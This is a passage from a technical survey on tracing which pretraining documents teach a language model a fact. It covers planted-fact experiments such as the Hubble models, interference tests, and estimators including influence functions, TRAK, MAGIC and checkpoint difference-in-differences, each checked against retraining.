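They also propose a direct test for interference, called continual pretraining dependence testing. They define two experiments as independent if adding one to the training run does not change the distribution of the other's outcome. Checking this with full runs would use the compute the method is meant to save, so they use short runs.

1. Take a checkpoint of the model from partway through pretraining.
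2. Train it for 100 more steps, with text from a single experiment in place of about 1% of the data.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
4. Repeat this for every experiment, and once more with all of them together.

The test can detect interactions. Bordt and Pawelczyk applied it to benchmarks and found that training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, and the result was the same with a much later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

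A null result here rules out only fairly large interactions, because the confidence interval used to judge significance was twice as wide as the gap between a score's highest and lowest values during 2,000 steps of ordinary training. Interactions that build up slowly over 100,000 steps would also go unnoticed.

The test also doesn't work for removals. Bordt and Pawelczyk had to exclude one of the ten experiments, which kept certain sequences out of the whole run, because leaving out a text for 100 steps has no effect on a model that has already trained on it many times. Leave-fact-out experiments on real facts have the same problem, so the test works only for planted facts.

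For fact tracing, the main limitation is that the ten experiments differ so much from each other. Arithmetic problems may well have no effect on questions about an invented government of Mars. But the test treats the four fictional passages as one experiment, so it can't show whether training on one changes the answers to questions about another. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour, which applies to a thousand invented facts in the same format.

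### The Hubble models

Wei and colleagues came closer to planting thousands of facts at random. Their eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard version is ordinary web text, and the perturbed version adds sixteen sets of planted documents to the same text, ranging from book passages to test questions.

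Three of the sets contain facts that one can ask about:

- short biographies of invented people, filled in from a template with details such as birthplace, university, occupation and email address
- the opening sentences of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which describe real applicants
- questions from PopQA, a trivia test, together with their answers

For most sets, a random draw assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Higher counts use more tokens, so few texts got them. For every text that appeared 256 times, about ten appeared once and 28 didn't appear at all. The planted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the training tokens in the shorter runs and 0.016% in the longer ones.

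They inserted each copy between two documents in an existing training sequence, then trimmed the sequence to its original length. Each sequence received at most one copy, and no copy was cut in two.

Because each biography's dose was drawn at random, one model is enough to show the effect of the dose. The table shows how often the model assigns a higher likelihood to a planted biography than to one with zero copies, where 0.5 is chance. The second row shows the same comparison for a standard model, which trained on none of the biographies.

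| Copies planted | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed model, 1B, 500 billion tokens | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Standard model, 8B, 500 billion tokens | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.486 | 0.516 |

The second row stays close to 0.5, as it should if the draw produced comparable groups. In the first row, a single copy makes no detectable difference, but 64 copies separate most planted biographies from the rest.

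These figures measure the likelihood of the text. When Wei and colleagues tested recall, accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could identify a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but much less accurately if it gave only the person's name. The models could complete a person's random identification code from the preceding text but not from the name alone.

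A fact-tracing experiment needs name-only recall, and varied wording may help with that. In another pair of runs, Wei and colleagues replaced the identical copies with paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 mini. At high doses, the larger model then answered name-only questions better than the model trained on exact copies. The smaller model still couldn't generate the details, so the benefit may depend on model size.

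The dose also has to be stated relative to the amount of other training data. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the same number of copies when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The copies were further apart in the longer run and more text followed each one, so the model had more opportunity to forget them. The effect of 16 copies in a short run therefore can't be assumed to hold in a longer one.

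Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 A100-hours, and an 8-billion-parameter model took 7,620. If training time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the eight core models took about 105,000 A100-hours, out of about 200,000 for the whole project. The pair that needs the least compute, one standard and one perturbed small model, takes about 2,300 A100-hours and yields dose curves for all sixteen sets of texts.

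### Interference between planted facts

The main objection to all these designs is that a model learns everything with the same parameters, so planting one fact may make another easier or harder to learn. Wei and colleagues checked for this by training three more small models, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the personal information and one with only the test questions. Each behaved like the model trained on all three when tested on its own domain. This is stronger evidence than the 100-step test because it comes from complete training runs. But the model with only personal information still trained on all of the biographies, so the check can't detect interference between biographies.

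Some of their other results show that texts of the same kind do interfere. One of the sets, ELLie, tests whether models understand sentences with omitted words. The standard models got almost none of its questions right, while the perturbed models got more than half right, even among questions with zero copies. Wei and colleagues found that many questions shared their first sentence, and that the draw had put some of them in the zero-copy group and others in groups with many copies, so the supposed controls had in effect been planted too. They concluded that the set couldn't be used to study dilution.

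Interference can also lower the recall of the controls. WinoGrande tests common sense with pairs of almost identical sentences that have opposite answers. Wei and colleagues planted one sentence from a pair and tested the models on the other. The perturbed models did worse on the unplanted sentences than on unrelated questions they had never seen, presumably because they repeated the memorized answer.

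These two cases bias the estimated effect in opposite directions. Suppose recall is 45% for planted facts and would be 4% in a model trained without any planted text, so the true effect is 41 points. If the other facts raise recall of the omitted ones to 10%, the comparison within the run gives 35 points, and if they lower it to 1%, the comparison gives 44. A control run without planted text reveals such shifts, and Wei and colleagues have one for every core model. For example, even their biographies with zero copies became more likely after the model had trained on others from the same template. Held-out papers showed the same kind of spillover in the OLMo 2 paired run.

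However, the planted facts may also interfere with each other, and a control run can't reveal this. A model that trains on a thousand invented people with similar names may confuse their universities, and each fact would then have a smaller effect than if it had been planted alone. The experimenter would underestimate what the documents can do and couldn't detect the error from the omitted facts.

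Experimenters can prevent the ELLie problem by grouping related facts and drawing whole groups instead of single facts. Facts belong in the same group if they share a person or a sentence, or if the answer to one follows from another. Grouping leaves fewer independent units, so the estimates become less precise.

Researchers could measure confusion between unrelated facts by varying how many they plant. One run would contain 100 invented facts, and a second would add 900 more while keeping the original 100 at the same dose. If recall of the shared 100 is the same in both runs, planting 1,000 facts together is safe at that dose. Neither Bordt and Pawelczyk nor Wei and colleagues report such a comparison. It would take about 420 H100-hours per seed if restricted to the last stage of training the 1-billion-parameter model.

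## Cheaper estimates and how well they match retraining

Planting many facts in each run reduces the compute needed per fact, but it still requires at least one new training run. Attribution estimates are predictions of what a retrained model would do, made from existing models or from one run that the developer can repeat. When researchers have compared these estimates with retrained models, agreement has ranged from almost none to nearly perfect.

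### Influence functions

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s. Instead of removing a training document, one imagines lowering its weight in training by a tiny amount, works out how the best parameters would shift, and extends that shift in a straight line until the weight reaches zero:

rise in L(q) without z ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

As in the plain gradient dot product, L is the prediction error, q is the query and z is the training document. N is the number of training documents. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training error curves in each direction. A model can move far in a flat direction without making its other predictions much worse, so H⁻¹ gives those directions more weight.

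The formula works well in simple models. Suppose a model has one parameter and is trained to minimize half the average squared distance to the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Training sets the parameter to their average, 6. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 6 − 10 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing 10 shifts the parameter by −4/5, to 5.2. Retraining without 10 gives 5, the average of the other four numbers.

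In neural networks, influence function estimates often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts.

1. The formula starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from scratch and may end at a different solution.
2. Inverting H usually requires an extra damping term, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
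3. Training usually stops before the error reaches its minimum, so part of the measured change only reflects further training.
4. The true response to removing a document is curved, and the formula follows a straight line.
5. For a large model, computers can only approximate H⁻¹.

The first three parts dominated in the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, including a small language model. They arise because the formula tracks a different quantity, which the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and not because of calculation errors. Computing the PBRF involves starting from the finished model and raising its error on one training example, while penalizing changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the training data.

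The table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three measured effects on test error, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

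The poor results in the first column are only weak evidence against these estimates. Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples, one at a time, and with 20 points a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance. Nguyen and colleagues found that training noise can swamp the effect of a single example, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect might correlate weakly with single retraining runs.

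Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative gold standard and show that it can find mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for fact tracing. If four documents state a fact, the PBRF for one of them penalizes any change to the model's predictions on the other three. It measures how easily the trained model could unlearn a document, which doesn't show whether the model would have learned the fact without that document. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also approximates the PBRF, so the same caution applies to large language models.

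Influence scores can still identify a *group* of documents that matters. In the mT5 test by Yu and colleagues, removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest caused the largest drops in recall. The scores are less reliable for predicting the size of the drop, because the straight-line error and the gap between the two starting points both grew as Bae and colleagues removed more examples.

### TRAK

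TRAK replaces the neural network with a much simpler model for which good leave-one-out formulas exist.

1. Linearize the model. Close to the finished parameters, its output is roughly a linear function of them, so the network behaves like a logistic regression in which each training example's gradient serves as its input.
2. Project the gradients. Multiplying each one by a random matrix shortens it from millions of numbers to a few thousand and roughly preserves the dot products.
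3. Score each training example with an approximate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset.
5. Set small scores to zero.

For one model, the score in step 3 is

score(z, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) · (1 − p(z))

Here φ is a projected gradient, Φ stacks the projected gradients of all training examples, and p(z) is the probability the model gives to the right answer on z. The middle term replaces H⁻¹. Yu and colleagues dropped the last factor when they improved TRAK on FTRACE-TREX. Averaging over random subsets in step 4 reduces seed noise and is also meant to help with duplicated training examples.

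On CIFAR-10, *TRAK* reports a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.355 with 100 trained models. Five models with 20 checkpoints each did almost as well, at 0.329. There is less room to reduce compute by stopping training early. In a version with shorter projections, stopping all 100 models after one pass over the data gave an LDS of 0.100, compared with 0.308 after 25 passes.

TRAK is about as accurate as datamodels and takes less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK with 100 models did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models at finding a small set of training images whose removal changes a prediction.

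An LDS of 0.355 is still modest. Under the noise correction of Vary and colleagues, a perfect method would score about 0.77 in a test of this kind, so TRAK's correlation with the noise-free effects is perhaps 0.46, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variance. Attribution scores this accurate are useful for choosing which documents to test by retraining, but they can't replace the retraining.

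### Differentiating through the training run

Influence functions and TRAK use finished models or a few checkpoints, while MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the whole training run. It gives each training document a weight, which is 1 if the document is included normally and 0 if it is left out. With the starting parameters and data order fixed, the final model's error on a query depends only on these weights. MAGIC then works backwards from the last update to the first, using the chain rule to add up how much each document's weight affected that error at each step.

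This yields a slope for every document at once. For a set S of documents,

predicted change in L(q) without S = −Σ slope(d), summed over the documents d in S

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96 for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. Unlike the older methods, MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly.

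*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 300 retrained models. On CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both removal levels. Andrew Ilyas is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent replication, but the estimates are far more accurate than any others here.

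Part of MAGIC's success comes from fixing the seed. It predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data, and the retrained models in the test share that model's seed. TRAK averages over seeds and can't predict what is specific to one seed, so the comparison somewhat favours MAGIC. A fixed seed suits a developer investigating a single released model, while effects averaged over seeds do not. Estimating the expected effect across seeds requires repeating MAGIC's calculation for several of them.

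MAGIC also requires smooth training, where a small change in the weights changes the slopes only slightly. Many standard training setups don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but this leaves out the documents used in those steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying algorithm, reports using it on models with up to 2 billion parameters. The language-model tests of MAGIC involved only fine-tuning, so they don't show how well it would trace facts through a full pretraining run.

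One MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. If the experimenters know which documents state a fact, as they do with planted ones, retraining without those documents takes less compute and measures the leave-fact-out effect directly. MAGIC is more useful when nobody knows which documents matter, because one calculation scores them all.

Several queries can share a calculation, because one backward pass can give the slopes for any weighted sum of queries. Chen and colleagues tried to recover 500 separate sets of slopes from far fewer passes, each with an extra forward pass. The table shows the LDS of SPELL, their better method for this, with 1% of the data removed.

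| Backward passes for 500 queries | 50 | 100 | 500 (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Language model, children's stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

MAGIC loses most of its advantage at these budgets. Planted facts might be an easier case. An experimenter could add up the log-probabilities of the answers to 1,000 planted facts and run one backward pass on the sum. If planting one fact hardly affects another, the slope for each planted document would mostly reflect its effect on its own fact. The experimenter could then estimate the leave-one-out effect of every planted document with the compute of three to five training runs, whereas measuring all of these effects by retraining would take too much compute to be practical.

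### Redundant documents and straight-line estimates

MAGIC's slopes describe what happens near the full training set, so they can badly underestimate the effect of removing every document on a fact. Suppose each of four documents halves the remaining chance that the model gets the fact wrong. If s is the total weight of the four documents, then

recall = 1 − (1/2)ˢ

Recall is 94% with all four documents and zero without them, so the true leave-fact-out effect is 94 percentage points. But the slope at s = 4 is only 4.3 points per document, so adding up the four slopes predicts a loss of 17 points.

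The high LDS doesn't rule out this failure. A random 1% of a large training set contains all four documents about once in 100 million draws, so retraining 300 models would practically never test for it. One could calculate the slopes again with the four documents at three-quarters, half and a quarter of their weight and average the results, but this would take far more compute than retraining once without them.

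### Documents seen and not yet seen

Checkpoints from a single training run can be compared without any new training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) does this using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. Suppose a model trains on some documents between two checkpoints and never trains on others. The average log-probabilities per token below are invented.

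| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents trained on in between | −3.10 | −2.95 | +0.15 |
| Held-out documents | −3.00 | −2.90 | +0.10 |
| Difference between the groups | −0.10 | −0.05 | **+0.05** |

The model improved by 0.10 nats on the held-out documents without training on them. If it would have improved equally on the trained documents without training on those, the remaining 0.05 nats of improvement on them is the effect of training. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give the effect the wrong sign, because the trained documents were harder to begin with.

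The key assumption is *parallel trends*, which means that if the model had not trained on the first group of documents, its performance on them would have changed by the same average amount as its performance on the held-out ones. The two groups may start at different levels. The method also assumes that training on a document has no effect before it happens.

Parallel trends are plausible if the model trains on randomly chosen documents in random order. The trends can differ if the groups contain different kinds of text. In the OLMo 2 planting experiment, held-out arXiv papers gained so much more than held-out StackExchange posts that using the posts as the comparison group for the papers would add a false effect larger than the true one.

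Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Checkpoints were available every 1,000 steps, so each group contained about a million text sequences, and they sampled 100 from each. The method estimates the average effect for a group but can't identify which document in it mattered.

The immediate effect of training was larger when the learning rate was high, but more of that effect was later lost. At the end of the first pass over the data, the documents seen last had the largest effects. These estimates are observational, but in the OLMo 2 experiment, which had a separate control run, early documents also produced larger but less durable gains. This agreement gives some reassurance that the checkpoint method gets the overall pattern right.

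The same comparison could measure recall of planted facts. Experimenters would plant each fact in only one interval, test the model on all the facts at the checkpoints before and after that interval, and subtract the change in recall of held-out facts from the change for planted ones. This would fix the main weakness of the experiment by Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, whose only baseline was the model before planting.

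It would be much harder to apply to real facts, because the facts not mentioned in a given interval are mostly rare. There is no reason to expect a model to improve on rare and common facts at the same rate.

### Small models as stand-ins

Retraining a small model many times takes far less compute than retraining a large one once. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) tested whether the results carry over by training models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same range of datasets. The small model took 175 times less compute to train. Its test losses correlated highly with those of the large model, though the strength of the correlation depended on the test data and the size of the small model.

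This is good evidence for choosing between whole datasets, where the effects on average loss are large, but we can infer little from it about whether the same document teaches both models the same fact. We can't use a small model to measure how removing a document affects a fact the model never learns, and Chang and colleagues' smallest model recalled only half as many facts as their largest.

Lesci and colleagues found that the pattern of memorization over training in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model could be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model, but less well from those in the two smallest models. They suspect this is because the training of those two models was unstable. These patterns are again averages over many documents, and they describe how likely the model finds text.

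Experiments closer to recall give more reason for caution, because results from a small model would have understated how much the documents can help a larger one. When Nadkarni and colleagues moved relevant documents to an earlier part of training, MMLU scores rose far more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Paraphrased biographies helped only the larger Hubble model answer questions that gave just a person's name.

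It is therefore reasonable to test a method on a small model, for example by checking whether removing TRAK's top documents lowers recall, but effect sizes for individual facts need to be checked at the larger size.

### The circularity problem

Scoring other methods against the best available estimate avoids the heavy compute of retraining, but if a method makes the same mistake as the estimate, their agreement makes both look right.

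The results on FTRACE-TREX show the danger of judging attribution methods against each other instead of against retraining. As published, TRAK, EK-FAC and the plain dot product all give little weight to training examples that the model already predicts with confidence. If any one of them had been used as ground truth, the other two would have scored better for sharing this down-weighting, and a method without it might have scored worse. Only retraining showed that removing the down-weighting made all three better at finding the examples that mattered.

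*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* defines a document's influence as how far its update moves the model towards its final parameters. The paper's checkpoint-based estimate had a correlation with the exact value of 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training. The approximation works for that purpose, but even perfect agreement with the exact value, or with the PBRF, would not show whether the model would have lacked a fact without the document.

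Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, offer a better example of validation, although their subject is tables. They used a tabular foundation model, which learns from many artificial prediction tasks and can then fill in a missing column in a new table. Most such models are trained on a continuous stream of new tasks, so removing one task would have no clear meaning. Bouadi and colleagues instead generated 5,000 tasks once, froze the collection, and recorded how they made each one.

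One experiment scored every task with an attribution method, removed the top 5%, the bottom 5% or a random 5%, and retrained from scratch. Every run used matched seeds and the same number of updates, so removing tasks made the training data less varied without shortening training. This avoids the confound in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, where the model with less data also trained for fewer steps.

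Performance was the average area under the ROC curve on 22 real datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the tasks ranked highest by influence functions lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for random tasks, while removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003. The random removals had a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, so the drop from removing the top tasks is large compared with that variation. With 10% removed, influence functions beat random removal by 0.008, TracIn by 0.002 and TRAK by 0.001. Those differences are too close to the noise to rank the methods firmly.

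Bouadi and colleagues also tested how well the methods found tasks of a relevant type. Some of the artificial tasks contained a misleading shortcut. For a test that involved shortcuts, matching tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole collection, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But removing the tasks picked by influence functions did more damage than removing TracIn's picks, even when all the candidates contained a shortcut. Knowing how a task was made was not enough to tell how much the model had learned from it, and the same may be true of knowing which documents state a fact.

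An estimate has to be tested against the kind of retraining it will be used to predict. MAGIC's high LDS supports using it for small random removals, but that score doesn't test what happens when every document about a fact is removed. Likewise, an estimate that works for planted facts may fail for natural ones, which a model can also learn indirectly.

### How many facts to retrain

Checking an estimate doesn't require retraining for every fact it covers. If experimenters draw n facts at random and compare the estimated effects with the retrained ones, then detecting a correlation of r with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

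n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

This gives about 30 facts for r = 0.5 and about 85 for r = 0.3. It is therefore fairly easy to show that an estimate is better than chance, but measuring how good it is takes more facts. If the correlation is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 facts and 0.39 to 0.60 with 200. A very accurate estimate is easier to confirm because the interval is narrower, at 0.83 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.9 over 50 facts.

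Training noise raises the number of facts needed to detect a correlation. If the noise in each retrained effect varies as much as the true effects do from fact to fact, even a perfect estimate would correlate at only about 0.71 with the measured effects. An estimate that correlates at 0.5 with the true effects would then appear to correlate at 0.35, and detecting that would take about 60 facts instead of 30. More seeds per fact would reduce the noise, but they use up runs that could test other facts.

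One retraining run can test many facts at once. Two runs per seed can cover all 200 planted facts if each run omits the documents for a different half. For natural facts, this works best when each fact appears in few documents, since removing all the text about 100 famous people would change much else in the model.

The same retrained facts can correct the estimate's average error. Suppose an estimate puts the average leave-fact-out effect at 12 percentage points over 10,000 facts. For a random 50 of them, it predicts 11 points on average, but retraining gives 20. The corrected average for all 10,000 is then

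12 + (20 − 11) = 21 points

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Its accuracy depends on how much the errors vary. If they have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correction has a standard error of 25/√50, or about 3.5 points. The correction fixes the average but not the individual estimates. It also works only if the 50 facts are a random sample. Choosing facts that take less compute to test by retraining, such as those with few documents, would leave out the redundant facts on which straight-line estimates do worst.
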